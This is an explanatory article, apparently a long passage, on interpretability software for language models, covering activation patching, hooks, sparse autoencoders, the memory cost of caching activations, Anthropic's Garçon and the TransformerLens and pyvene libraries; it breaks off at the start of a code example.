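# Interpretability software inside frontier AI laboratories and in open-source libraries

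## What an interpretability experiment needs from its software

Interpretability software lets researchers read, store, display and change the values that a neural network computes while it processes an input. Most of its users work in mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to understand how a network reaches its decisions. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) judge such understanding by whether it helps someone predict what the network will do or control it more precisely. The networks studied are now mostly large language models, which take a text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next token. Training sets the billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, that the model uses to make this prediction. Someone can have all the weights and still not know why the model gave a particular answer.

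Frontier laboratories, the companies that train the most capable models, have written their own interpretability software, which outsiders know only from what the laboratories publish. University groups and independent researchers mostly depend on public software libraries and on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The software's basic job is the same for both groups, and one small experiment on an open-weight model involves most of it.

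### A small experiment

Suppose a researcher wants to find out where a model stores the information that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. They could study Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta with eight billion parameters. Like most current language models, it is a transformer, which consists mainly of a stack of layers. Each of its 32 layers has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. The values these parts compute on a given input are called activations.

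For every token the model also keeps a running vector, here 4,096 numbers long. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream and defines it as the sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its output to it. Layers pass information to one another only through the stream, so it is a natural place to start looking.

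The usual method is activation patching, which Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, break down into three runs of the model:

1. The researcher runs the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves the activations of interest. Saving them for later use is activation caching.
2. The researcher runs "The Colosseum is in" and records the output, which should favour "Rome".
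3. The researcher runs the Colosseum prompt again, but this time the software overwrites one activation with its saved counterpart from the Eiffel Tower run.

If the model now answers "Paris", the replaced activation probably carried something the answer depends on. The two prompts should have the same number of tokens, so that each position in one has a counterpart in the other.

Often the answer shifts only part of the way, and the researcher needs a measure. Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference. A logit is the raw score that a model gives to a possible next token, and the logit difference (LD) here is the score of "Paris" minus the score of "Rome". The effect of a patch is then

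effect = (LD in the patched run − LD in the Colosseum run) / (LD in the Eiffel Tower run − LD in the Colosseum run)

In a hypothetical example, the difference is +4 on the Eiffel Tower prompt, −4 on the Colosseum prompt and +2 after the patch, so the effect is 6/8, or 0.75. A value of 1 means that the patch fully restored the first answer.

Each patch tests one activation. Covering the residual stream at all 32 layers for a six-token prompt takes 32 × 6 = 192 patched runs, and patching smaller components takes more. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, advise starting with the residual stream and moving to smaller components afterwards. They also warn that the direction of the patch matters. If a component produces the right answer only when two earlier components, A and B, both supply correct information, copying A's correct activation into the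 Colosseum run changes nothing, because B is still wrong. Copying A's wrong activation into the Eiffel Tower run breaks the answer, which reveals A's role. If either A or B alone would suffice, only the copy into the Colosseum run reveals A's role.

The choice of the second prompt can alter the findings too. Zhang and Nanda repeated a known experiment on factual recall in GPT-2 XL, an older and smaller model, with two ways of corrupting the prompt. When they added random noise to the subject's name, the effect peaked clearly around layer 16. The peak was far weaker when they swapped in the name of a similar subject. Across their variants of the experiment, noise gave a peak two to five times as high. One version of an experiment is therefore rather weak evidence, and software that makes it easy to run many versions affects how far anyone should trust the result.

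Steering needs the same access to the model, but its purpose is to change the model's behaviour. The researcher adds a vector to an activation instead of replacing it. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (Desai, Huang and Zhu, 2026) defines this vector, v, as the difference between activations recorded under two contrasting conditions, scaled to length one. The software then adds αv to an activation h, where α sets the strength of the steering. If α is too large, the generated text can become degenerate.

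### Hooks

All of this requires access to values in the middle of a computation. PyTorch, the programming library on which most open-weight models run, provides it through hooks, which are functions that a researcher attaches to named points in the model. When the computation reaches one of those points, PyTorch passes the current activation to the function, which can save a copy or return a replacement. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) gives an example on Llama 3.1 8B in six lines of code. A hook in layer 16 sets three neurons to 10 on the prompt "The truth is the", and the model's answer changes to something like "lie".

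Ordinary hooks give access only to what goes into and comes out of a module, PyTorch's unit of model code, and this limit has shaped the public tools. According to the documentation of graphpatch, a patching library, a researcher who wants a value from inside a module has to rewrite the model's code. Libraries can take over that work and give the important points standard names. *The Hook System*, a documentation page for TransformerLens, the best-known such library, shows how to save the residual stream after one chosen layer with a single call that contains the name of the point.

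A researcher may need access to a great many points in a model. In *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026) trained 482 small decoders, each of which translates the activation at one point into a prediction of the next token. They trained six for each of the 80 layers of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, plus two more. Changing an activation did not necessarily have the most effect at the points where a behaviour showed most clearly. A tool that can read activations everywhere but change them at only a few points would miss some of the points where changes have the most effect.

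### Features

Single neurons make poor units of analysis because many of them respond to several unrelated things, as Sharkey and colleagues describe. Researchers have therefore looked for directions in the space of activations that each represent one thing. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rebuild an activation from a few active entries out of a large set. These entries, called features, often match recognisable concepts. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) cites a feature from a set of about 131,000 for one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, whose residual stream has 4,096 values per token.

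A feature dashboard is a page that shows the texts that activate a feature most strongly and the feature's effect on the model's output. A person or another model uses it to decide what the feature stands for. A transcoder is a network that predicts a layer's output from the layer's input using sparse features. Transcoders make it possible to draw an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced other features and the output on one prompt.

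SAEs need software that can handle far more data than the patching experiment, which uses only a handful of activations from two sentences. An SAE learns from a model's activations on a large body of text, and someone then has to produce and store a dashboard for each of the SAE's many thousands of features.

### Why size changes the task

Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and a residual stream of width 4,096, and computers usually store each value in 2 bytes. Storing the residual stream once per layer for one token therefore takes 4,096 × 32 × 2 = 262,144 bytes, or about 262 KB. A million tokens, the length of about eight novels, take about 262 GB. The same calculation for all three sizes of the family, using the dimensions Meta gives in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), gives the following results.

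| Model | Layers | Width | Residual stream, one token | Residual stream, a million tokens | Weights at 2 bytes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 4,096 | 262 KB | 262 GB | 16 GB |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 8,192 | 1.31 MB | 1.31 TB | 140 GB |
| Llama 3 405B | 126 | 16,384 | 4.13 MB | 4.13 TB | 810 GB |

These figures cover the residual stream alone. Saving the attention and MLP outputs too triples them. For a text of 1,500 tokens on the 70B model, Desai and colleagues put one kind of activation at 1.97 GB and all three at about 5.9 GB. A program that converts every activation into scores for the whole vocabulary at once produces even more data, since Llama's vocabulary has 128,000 entries. Good software saves only what the researcher requests. Where possible, it also reduces the data before anything leaves the machine that runs the model, for instance by keeping only the ten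 strongest activations of each neuron.

Another difficulty, visible in the last column of the table, is that some models do not fit on one server. Meta trained Llama 3 405B on servers with eight GPUs (the processors that run neural networks) of 80 GB each, or 640 GB per server, but the weights need 810 GB at this precision. Engineers divide a model of that size in two main ways, often together. Tensor parallelism splits individual weight matrices across GPUs. Pipeline parallelism gives each GPU a group of consecutive layers.

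A model divided across GPUs has no single place to attach a hook. Under tensor parallelism, a function running on one GPU may receive only that GPU's share of an activation, and the software must collect the other shares before the researcher can use it. Under pipeline parallelism, layer 5 and layer 100 may be on different machines, so an experiment that involves both has to move data between them. *Garcon* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) reports that Anthropic's interpretability researchers ran into this problem early and found no obvious way to extend the usual notebook-and-hooks workflow beyond one machine.

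Collecting the pieces also takes time. In *FlexModel*, Choi, Asif and colleagues (2023) measured the delay on an artificial network of 32 layers and width 4,096, split across four GPUs with a hook on every layer. A pass without hooks took 0.12 seconds. Gathering the full activations raised this to 0.40 seconds, and copying them to main memory raised it to 6.07 seconds, or 2.63 with a faster copying method. Most of the delay therefore came from moving activations off the GPUs. The times themselves are a poor guide to the delay in a real experiment today, because the network was artificial and every layer had a hook.

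Researchers need software for three tasks, and the history from 2021 to late 2026 is organised around them. The first is running experiments, which means reading, saving and replacing activations on a model of any size. The second is training features and browsing them. The third is serving large models, which means keeping a model loaded on many GPUs and running at a useful speed while hooks still work. Serving often involves co-tenancy, in which several users run different experiments on one loaded copy. Inference servers, the programs that companies use to answer many requests at once, are fast partly because they discard activations as soon as possible, so there is a trade-off between speed and access to activations.

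### Missing tools, missing weights, missing computing power

The tooling gap is the difference between what researchers can do with laboratory software and what they can do with public software, given the same model and hardware. The definition holds these two fixed because a university researcher may also lack access to the model or money for the hardware. Companies keep the weights of many leading models secret, and no public library can attach a hook to a model that its user cannot load. One GPU cannot hold Llama 3 405B, however good the software.

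Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues begin with these two shortages, of model access and computing resources, and count engineering barriers as part of the second. Later they treat engineering as a separate burden: a scientist who has the hardware must still fit the experiment's code to the way the model is divided, compressed and deployed. The separate treatment is more useful because the remedies differ, since funding for GPUs does not by itself produce a program that collects activations from them.

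A university group might have an open-weight model and enough GPUs to run it, but lack software that can save the model's activations. Releasing a closed model's weights would not help this group, and neither would more GPUs if its analysis program can use only one.

The work of Desai and colleagues at Stevens Institute of Technology comes close to this case. They had four GPUs with 192 GB of memory in total for Llama 3.1 70B, whose weights take up about 140 GB. LogitLens4LLMs, an existing public program that decodes each layer's activations into words, was written for a single GPU and ran out of memory on the larger models, so the group wrote its own program. They were able to compare the two methods on Llama 3.1 8B, using the same four GPUs for both. The older method, which reran the model for each layer, took 833 seconds to analyse 500 tokens. The new method took 20 seconds, saving the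 activations during a single pass and decoding them at the end.

The model and hardware were identical, so the forty-fold difference comes from software. However, the test compared only one public program, which the group had to reimplement, with a home-made replacement. It did not include a laboratory's tool or the stronger public libraries. The speeds the paper gives for the larger models call for more caution, because the caption of one table still contains a reminder to replace dummy values with measured results. The case shows that a group with weights and hardware can be stuck because it lacks the software. It does not show how much further a laboratory would have got, although Anthropic had a tool for models on several machines more than four years earlier.

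Desai and colleagues overcame the tooling gap by doing the engineering themselves, which suggests that the gap demands extra time and skill more than it prevents the work. But Choi and colleagues argue that many researchers who know machine learning well cannot contribute to work on large models because they lack a background in distributed computing. Unless someone publishes and maintains a tool, the next group has to repeat the engineering.

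Tools and computing power are harder to separate than the definition suggests. A program that runs forty times slower uses forty times as many GPU hours, so a group with poor software may sincerely report that it is short of GPUs. A shared remote service supplies both software and hardware, so it is hard to tell which one its users lacked. Laboratory researchers have the weights, the GPUs and the tools, so when they study a larger model than a university group does, it is impossible to tell from that alone which of the three made the difference.

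## 2021: Anthropic's Garçon

Before most of the work on language models, researchers who studied image networks had good public tools. In 2018 Google Brain released Lucid, a library that generates images to show what a neuron responds to. Olah and Satyanarayan (2018) announced it in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, along with notebooks that let readers reproduce the team's pictures by clicking a button. By version 0.3, Lucid had one interface for 27 vision models. OpenAI then used Lucid to build Microscope, a website with pictures for every neuron in eight or nine well-known vision models (OpenAI's announcement gives both numbers). Microscope went online in April 2020, and InfoQ (2020) reported that it also showed the existing images that activated each neuron most strongly.

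Every neuron in Microscope had its own web address. If someone claimed that a neuron in the network InceptionV1 detects cars by combining a wheel detector with a window detector, others could open the three pages and check. OpenAI said that exploring neurons now took seconds instead of minutes, and that other groups no longer had to use the hundreds of GPU hours that a full set of pictures can take. It hoped Microscope would support Circuits, a series of articles in the online journal Distill that tried to reverse-engineer vision networks from their neurons and connections. When Distill went on hiatus, former contributors who had moved to Anthropic continued the work on Anthropic's website *Transformer Circuits Thread*, where they studied language models.

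Microscope did not suit the new subject well because OpenAI had made its pictures in advance, so a visitor could look up a neuron but could not run the network on a new input or change an activation. In 2020 OpenAI wrote that interpretability needed comparatively little computing power. But twenty months later Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic were working with models too large for one machine, and they had built Garçon to run experiments on them from an ordinary notebook. The team included Chris Olah, who had worked on both Lucid and Microscope. Most of what outsiders know about Garçon comes from the note the team published on 22 December 2021.

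### A remote model in a notebook

Garçon consists of a server, which holds the model on as many GPUs as it needs, and a client, which runs in the researcher's notebook or script. To start a server, the researcher supplies a name and the path to a model in Anthropic's storage, and the software works out the model's configuration and the number of GPUs. The researcher then connects to the server by name, and the model appears in the notebook as an ordinary Python object. A server started from inside a notebook takes its name from the model's path, so running the same cell again reconnects to it instead of loading a second copy. It shuts down after an hour without use, which frees the GPUs if the researcher forgets about it.

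The simplest request is a forward pass, in which the researcher sends a text and receives the logits for every token. Garçon also runs backward passes, which calculate how much a small change in the model's internal values would alter a score the researcher defined.

The models have named probe points, where a researcher can read or change activations. For example, `layers.4.mlp.post_activation` refers to the MLP neurons of layer 4 after the activation function. The researcher writes a probe function and attaches it to a point. The function works like a PyTorch hook, but it also receives a "save context", an object on the server where it can store data.

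Reading an activation takes three steps:

1. The researcher writes a function that copies the activation into the save context, and attaches it to the probe point.
2. The researcher runs the prompt. When the computation reaches layer 4, the server runs the function and keeps the copy.
3. The researcher requests the recordings, and the server returns whatever the functions saved, listed by probe point.

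Ablating a neuron means switching it off to see what depends on it. In the team's example, a function receives the values of all the neurons in layer 4 for every token, just before the activation function is applied. It sets the values of neuron 123 to zero and returns the result. Common activation functions such as ReLU and GELU map zero to zero, so with either of them the neuron contributes nothing to the layer's output. The researcher can then compare the logits with those of an ordinary pass. Elhage and colleagues mention that they might use a mean activation instead of zero. If a neuron's value is normally far from zero, the unusual value may itself alter what later layers compute, and a researcher could mistake this for the loss of the neuron's information.

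For activation patching, the researcher combines the two operations.

Garçon sends the functions to the server using cloudpickle, a Python module that packages code so that another process can run it. A researcher can therefore write a new measurement in a notebook and apply it to a model running on several machines without changing the server's software. Several people can use one server because it keeps separate recordings for each connection. The server runs any code it receives. Colleagues in one company may accept this, but it may not be safe for strangers to share a server.

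### Why researchers send code to the server

Elhage and colleagues admit that the interface is somewhat unwieldy, because a researcher needs several steps to get one activation and the server has to hold data between them. With probes, Garçon saves only the activations the researcher requests. A simpler interface would run the model and let the researcher ask for any activation afterwards, but the server would then have to save every activation of a large model.

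The team also wanted to shrink the data before it left the server. A researcher may need only one token of a long prompt, or only a summary such as the L2 norm (the length of a vector). For a residual stream of width 4,096, calculating the norm on the server means sending back one number per token instead of 4,096.

Finally, some questions concern a whole body of text, so a function must be able to keep data from one pass to the next. The team gives the example of searching potentially millions of training examples for the tokens that activate each neuron most strongly. These tokens serve the same purpose as the strongly activating images in Microscope.

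Suppose an MLP layer has 16,384 neurons and the text has a million tokens. The layer produces about 16.4 billion activations, which take up about 33 GB at 2 bytes each. Keeping only the ten tokens that activate each neuron most strongly leaves 163,840 records. If each record stores the activation in 2 bytes and the token's position in 4, the records take up just under 1 MB.

In the save context, the function keeps a list of the ten tokens that have activated each neuron most strongly so far. If the text arrives in batches of 2,000 tokens, each batch produces about 66 MB of activations in this layer. The function updates the lists with any stronger activations and discards the rest. The result is exact because a discarded token already has at least ten others ranked ahead of it, and processing more text cannot change that.

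The lists also stay the same size no matter how long the text is, as the following figures for a hypothetical model with 32 such layers show.

| Length of text | All activations, one layer | All activations, 32 layers | Ten strongest per neuron, 32 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million tokens | 33 GB | 1.05 TB | 31 MB |
| 1 billion tokens | 33 TB | 1.05 PB | 31 MB |

Elhage and colleagues estimate that returning the full activations would slow such a search by orders of magnitude. They publish no timings, but the estimate is plausible for large jobs. Transferring 1.05 petabytes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second would take nearly ten days. At the same speed, the activations for one layer and a million tokens would take about 26 seconds, which a researcher could tolerate.

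This method works when a running summary such as a maximum, mean or count is enough, but training an SAE requires the activations themselves. By the time Anthropic published *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability* (2024), the team was storing activations in bulk and searching them for the tokens that most strongly activated each SAE feature.

Many experiments need far less than this, so the team wrote `easy_garcon`, a wrapper with a simpler, less powerful interface for work on a single text. Elhage and colleagues compared the probes to assembly language, the low-level code beneath more convenient programming languages, and expected to build further layers on top of them.

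### A thousand lines on top of existing systems

The server runs one process for each GPU. One process, rank 0, listens for requests from the notebook and broadcasts each one to the others. All the processes then carry out the request in sync. If the result is spread over several GPUs, the processes send their parts to rank 0, which returns the result to the notebook.

The processes have to work on the same request in sync because each holds only part of the model and needs intermediate results from the others during a pass. If one process started on a different request, the others could wait for data that never arrived.

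The researcher does not have to manage any of this, because Garçon moves the data even when an experiment uses probe points on different machines. Elhage and colleagues do not explain what a probe function receives when tensor parallelism splits a single activation across GPUs. In their ablation example, the function selects a neuron by its number in the layer, which suggests that it receives the full activation.

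Garçon's developers generally put flexibility ahead of speed, but they took some care with large arrays, which Garçon sends by a more direct route than ordinary Python data. Their experiments often involved tens of gigabytes of data.

Garçon took around 1,000 lines of code, but it builds heavily on software that Anthropic already had for running models across many GPUs. A university group would have had to write or find that software too. Anthropic's engineers also had an easier task than the developers of a public library, since they had to support only the models that the company trained.

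### Time to first plot

By the end of 2021 the team used Garçon for essentially all its interpretability work, and other teams at Anthropic used it for occasional exploration. Researchers used it even for models that would have fitted in a single notebook, partly because they could work with small and large models through the same interface.

Researchers also spent less time waiting for models to load. Loading even a mid-sized model onto a GPU can be slow, and in an ordinary notebook the researcher has to do it in every new session. The team kept servers running with commonly used models, so a new notebook could connect to one that was already loaded. Elhage and colleagues judge this benefit by the "time to first plot", a phrase from users of the Julia programming language. Here it means the time between starting a new experiment and seeing its first graph.

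Anthropic's researchers note that people in deep learning often overlook loading time because training a large model takes so long anyway. But an interpretability experiment may need only a few seconds of computation. If the model takes three minutes to load and the experiment takes ten seconds, the researcher spends about 95 percent of the time waiting for the model. OpenAI had made a similar argument for Microscope, and credited its quick feedback with helping the Circuits researchers discover unexpected features.

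A loaded model, however, occupies GPUs between experiments. A laboratory with many GPUs can leave several models running all day, but a group with four may need them for other work, so it could copy Garçon's design and still miss much of the benefit of keeping models loaded.

Nobody has published a measurement of how much time Garçon saved, and the praise for it in 2021 came from the people who built it. Anthropic's published research from that time is not strong evidence of its importance either. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, released alongside the Garçon note, is about small toy models, and Anthropic wrote in 2024 that its early papers had required relatively little engineering. Access to models on several machines may have mattered more for work that the team had not yet published. A common interface and less waiting seem more likely to have helped the published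 work of 2021.

### What Anthropic published and what it kept

The note on Garçon describes the interface, gives examples of its use, explains the design and outlines the implementation. Anthropic did not publish the code. Elhage and colleagues explain that it was closely tied to the company's model code and infrastructure, and they invited people at other laboratories who wanted to build something similar to contact them. They thought the way Garçon had changed their team's work with models was more valuable to others than the details of the program. Outsiders could still imitate the design, as the developer of TransformerLens did for that library's core features.

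Anthropic did release the code of *PySvelte*, a smaller tool for displaying results. Researchers write most deep learning code in Python, while the best tools for interactive graphics use web languages. With PySvelte, someone who knows web programming writes a graphic in Svelte, a framework for building web pages. Colleagues can then call it as a Python function in a notebook, pass it the arrays from an experiment, and publish the result as a web page. The public version includes a graphic from Anthropic's research that displays attention patterns, which show how strongly each token draws on the others.

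Anthropic labelled PySvelte "totally unsupported", and many of its features work only after the user writes a configuration file for their own systems. The company archived the repository, making it read-only, on 23 December 2021, the day after the date on the Garçon note. Its open licence still allows others to copy the code and develop it further. Lucid, by comparison, received changes until February 2023, five years after its release, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software.

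The release also included exercises and Anthropic's *Transformer Circuit Videos*, informal talks for colleagues at other institutions. Anthropic was thus fairly open with its ideas at this stage but much less open with software others could use.

### Garçon since 2021

The later evidence about Garçon comes from Anthropic's job advertisements. The version of *Research Engineer, Interpretability* online in April 2026 lists "Building Garcon" among the job's typical projects and describes it as a tool for extracting a model's internal activations. The version online in April 2024 also listed the tool.

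Anthropic was probably still using and developing a tool called Garçon in the spring of 2026, because it revised the tool's entry in its advertisements that year. In January the entry described Garçon as a way to reach a model's internals from a Jupyter notebook, but by April it no longer mentioned the notebook. Companies often reuse old text in advertisements, so an unchanged entry would have been weak evidence, but someone had evidently looked at this one and kept it. It is unknown how much of the 2021 code or design survives in the tool.

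Garçon's role may have narrowed since 2021, when researchers used it both to read and to change activations. In its April advertisement, Anthropic separately mentions a customised system for running models, which lets researchers edit activations during a forward pass, and a project to apply such changes at scale. It is unclear from the advertisement whether Garçon is now part of that system.

Security has also become a larger concern. In August 2026, Anthropic advertised for a *Software Engineer, Infrastructure, Interpretability* to be an early member of a new infrastructure effort. One of the typical projects is a "hardened research environment" in which researchers can experiment directly on the weights of frontier models. The advertisement does not mention Garçon, which had a different priority because its server was designed to run any code a colleague sent it.

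## From 2022: TransformerLens and pyvene

Neel Nanda, a co-author of the Garçon note, no longer had Garçon after he left Anthropic to do independent research. He explains in the TransformerLens README that open-source tools frustrated him so much that he wrote his own library. Excellent public software existed for using and training language models, but very little existed for looking inside them. The library dates from 2022 and was first called EasyTransformer.

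Nanda writes that Garçon's interface heavily inspired TransformerLens's core features, and he credits Elhage and Olah with showing how much good infrastructure helps exploratory research. Unlike Garçon, which runs the model on a server, TransformerLens runs it in the same process as the notebook. This makes the library much simpler to use, but the model has to fit on the researcher's own hardware. Nanda did not consider this a serious limitation, because he thought a small model in Colab, Google's online notebook service, was enough for many important open problems.

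### One transformer for many models

Most open-weight models run on code from Hugging Face's Transformers library, which has separate code and module names for each architecture. The first layer's attention module is `transformer.h.0.attn` in GPT-2 and `model.layers.0.self_attn` in Llama, so researchers have to change hooks written for one before using them on the other.

Nanda wrote a single transformer, `HookedTransformer`, with settings for the differences between models. When a researcher asks for GPT-2, the library downloads the weights, rearranges them to fit the common design and loads them. Over 40 models were available, according to the *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook*, an early introduction by Nanda. In all of them, `blocks.0.hook_resid_pre` is the residual stream as it enters the first layer, and `blocks.0.attn.hook_pattern` is that layer's attention pattern. This lets a researcher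 change the name of the model and run the same analysis again, according to TransformerLens' *Getting Started* page. But the model code is hard to read because it has to cover every variant.

The function `run_with_cache` runs a text through the model and returns the logits and the activations, which the researcher can look up by name. Elhage and colleagues had rejected such an interface for large models, but with a small model it is usually practical to save everything. For a text of 1,000 tokens, the residual stream at all 12 layers of the smallest GPT-2 takes about 37 MB at 4 bytes per value. The attention patterns take 576 MB, because each of the model's 144 attention heads produces a 1,000 × 1,000 table. Llama 3 70B has 5,120 heads, and its patterns for the same text would take about 10 GB even at 2 bytes per value. Researchers can avoid saving everything by giving the function a filter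 with the names of the activations they want.

The README lists research done with the library, including work on a four-layer transformer that completes Python documentation and on a model that plays the board game Othello. Both are the kind of small model Nanda had in mind, but the list is only weak evidence of how people use the library, because a maintainer chooses what goes on it.

### Changing the weights to make them easier to read

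By default, `HookedTransformer` also alters the weights as it loads them. Most of the changes concern layer normalisation, a step that rescales the residual stream before each attention part and each MLP reads it. For a vector x, the step computes

LN(x) = w ⊙ (x − μ)/σ + b

where μ is the mean of the numbers in x, σ is their standard deviation (with a tiny constant added to avoid division by zero), and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The model learned w and b in training. The next operation multiplies the result by a weight matrix W and adds a bias c. If n stands for (x − μ)/σ, the two steps together give

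(w ⊙ n + b)W + c = n(diag(w)W) + (bW + c)

The library can therefore replace W with diag(w)W and c with bW + c, and drop w and b from the normalisation step. Researchers call this folding. The division by σ has to stay, because σ depends on the input.

Folding helps anyone who wants to read the weights directly. Suppose a neuron has weights of 1 and 3 on two dimensions of the residual stream, and w is 2 for the first and 0.1 for the second. The original weights suggest that the neuron depends mostly on the second dimension. After folding, the weights are 2 and 0.3, which shows that the first matters far more. *further comments*, a page of notes on the library, also argues against studying w and W separately, since they always act together.

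TransformerLens also centres the weights that write to the residual stream, so that each layer's output has a mean of zero. This doesn't change what later layers compute, because layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the stream anyway. For example, a residual stream of (5, 1, 3) becomes (2, −2, 0). Both give the same result after normalisation, but their lengths are about 5.9 and 2.8.

A similar step centres the unembedding, the matrix that turns the final residual stream into logits. This shifts all the logits at a position by the same amount, which doesn't change the probabilities. Finally, the library moves the biases of the attention heads' value vectors into the attention layer's output bias. Each head takes a weighted average of value vectors, with weights that add up to 1, so a bias shared by every vector passes through the average unchanged and the library can add it afterwards.

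The altered model makes the same predictions as the original, apart from rounding errors, but many of its internal values are different. This does not affect the patching experiment with "Paris" and "Rome", because both runs use the same altered weights and the score is a difference between two logits. The differences can affect comparisons of residual stream lengths across tools. An SAE trained on the original activations can also give different results when applied to the altered ones.

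Centring the layers' outputs works only if the model's normalization subtracts the mean. Llama models use RMSNorm, a variant of LayerNorm that rescales the vector without subtracting the mean, so centring would change the model's outputs. A library that rewrites weights has to handle such details for every architecture it supports.

### The cost of rewriting every model

Each new architecture needed additions to the common transformer, and someone had to check that the result behaved like the original model. Larson (2026) recounts in *TransformerLens 3.0* that support lagged behind the models people wanted to study, and requests for specific models piled up. He calls the original design beautiful in theory, but any deviation from Hugging Face's version of a model could be a hidden bug.

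TransformerLens' *Releases* page lists some of these bugs. According to its notes, version 2.9.0 made several models behave more like their counterparts in Transformers. It also fixed a bug that made Bloom models produce strange output when the library reused stored attention values, a standard way to speed up text generation. A researcher may notice strange text, but a small error in an activation is harder to spot, and they could spend weeks explaining a detail that exists only in TransformerLens' copy of the model.

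Even a correct rewrite can give different numbers, because computers round after each operation. The difference is normally tiny, but mixture-of-experts models can amplify it. Their layers have several MLPs, called experts. A small router scores the experts for each token, and only the highest-scoring ones process that token. Mixtral, for example, has eight experts per layer and uses two for each token.

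Suppose two experts are nearly tied for second place, with scores of 1.237 and 1.236. In float16, a common 2-byte format, neighbouring numbers of this size are about 0.001 apart, so one rounding error can reverse the order. The token then goes through the other expert, whose output may be quite different, and later layers build on that output.

TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports that in tests with Mixtral in half precision, the absolute error in the logits, relative to the original model, had a standard deviation of around 0.002. It suggests either leaving the weights unprocessed or using a more precise number format. An error of 0.002 is negligible when a patch moves a logit difference by several points. But the standard deviation can hide much larger errors on a few tokens, and anyone studying the router needs to know which expert the original model would have chosen.

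### Version 3.0

Version 3.0 came out on 17 April 2026 and replaced the common transformer with `TransformerBridge` as the recommended way to load a model. The bridge keeps Hugging Face's own code and adds hooks to it:

1. The library loads the model from Hugging Face in the usual way and identifies its architecture.
2. It selects the adapter for that architecture, a piece of code that records which part of the model is the first layer's attention, which is its MLP, and so on.
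3. It wraps these parts and gives them uniform hook names.

Developers now write one adapter per architecture instead of a new version of the model. The bridge's proposal, *transformerlens bridge funding* on Manifund, also mentions using it in closed environments, on models that are not on Hugging Face. In principle, a company could write an adapter for a private model and analyse it with the public library.

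Larson claims support for 48 architectures and 9,000 models, compared with roughly two dozen model families in version 2.0. The architecture count is the better measure of progress, and it suggests that coverage about doubled. Many of the models share an architecture, so a single adapter can add many at once.

Old code still runs through a compatibility layer, but switching to the new loading function can change a notebook's activations even when its predictions stay the same. This happens because `HookedTransformer` folded and centred the weights, whereas the bridge leaves them as they are. According to TransformerLens's migration guide, researchers have to call `enable_compatibility_mode()` to get the old values back. The hook names have also changed, so `blocks.0.hook_resid_pre` is now `blocks.0.hook_in`, although the old name still works.

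The most important feature missing at launch was loading a model across several GPUs. Version 2.14.0 had offered this in a form that TransformerLens' *Releases* page described as more robust but still experimental. The new loading function also lacked the options to load only the first few layers and to set the context length. Larson planned to add both multi-device loading and documented support for quantised models, which store their weights in fewer bits, within about three months.

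Multi-device loading returned in a later 3.x version of TransformerLens. The documentation of the loading function, *transformer_lens.model_bridge.bridge module*, lists options for the number of GPUs, the memory to use on each and the context length. The function also accepts a quantised model that the researcher has already loaded through Hugging Face, but it still has no option to load only the first few layers. The GPU option works only with GPUs available to the notebook's own process, which are normally in one machine, whereas Garçon could run models on several machines in 2021.

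Hugging Face's code also limits what the bridge can do. `HookedTransformer` could start a run at a chosen layer from a saved residual stream, which is useful for patching because a patch at layer 20 does not affect layers 0 to 19. If a researcher patches the input of each layer of a 32-layer model in turn, starting at the patched layer avoids nearly half the computation. In the bridge, Hugging Face's code runs the layers one after another, and the developers found no safe way to start in the middle.

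#### How far the model counts go

By the summer of 2026, the TransformerLens README listed more than 15,000 models and 140 architecture families. One large update that summer added adapters for dozens of architectures, and its change log lists Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 as a co-author. In April, Larson had written that he was working on a tool that would use Claude to draft adapters. Adding support for new architectures, which once held the library back, has evidently become much faster.

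According to the same change log, the library's register contained 15,585 supported models in July, of which 1,109, or about 7 percent, had passed its checks. The developers ran this round of tests on ordinary processors at full precision, which limited them to models of up to about 10 billion parameters. For model families that have only larger models, they tested tiny stand-ins, often with random weights.

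Testing an adapter on a tiny stand-in model can show that it connects the right parts, but can miss serious errors. Trinity-Nano, a six-billion-parameter model from Arcee, has an extra normalisation step after each attention block and each MLP. The stand-in for its architecture had passed the tests. When the developers tried the real model with folded weights, its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, was 10.87 instead of 2.34. That is like guessing among more than 50,000 equally likely tokens instead of about 10, so the processed model was useless. The developers then switched off folding for this architecture.

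For many architectures, the bridge still uses its own implementation of the attention step so that researchers can access the values inside it. The developers found that this calculation encoded token positions incorrectly for Baidu's ERNIE 4.5, which shifted logits by up to 13.6, and corrected it in the same update. These cases suggest that the testing is effective, but anyone studying one of the roughly 14,000 unchecked models should first compare the bridge's logits with those from Hugging Face.

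### pyvene

*pyvene* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024), a library from researchers at Stanford and the Pr(Ai)²R Group, built on the original model code two years before TransformerLens did. It is used for interventions, the researchers' term for any change to a model's activations during a run. It works with PyTorch models, including transformers, recurrent networks and convolutional networks.

David Bau had already released a library of this kind, baukit, in 2022. Its users name a module and write a function that edits the module's output. Wu and colleagues accept that baukit and similar tools can swap activations between runs, but argue that this takes expert knowledge and a lot of code. In pyvene, the researcher describes the intervention in a configuration, and the library carries it out.

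A patching experiment on GPT-2 shows the difference. The aim is to take the residual stream after layer 8 at the word "Japan", put it in the place of "France" in an otherwise identical sentence, and see whether the answer moves from Paris towards Tokyo. In TransformerLens 3, the researcher writes the replacement as a function:

```python
model = TransformerBridge.boot_transformers("openai-community/gpt2")
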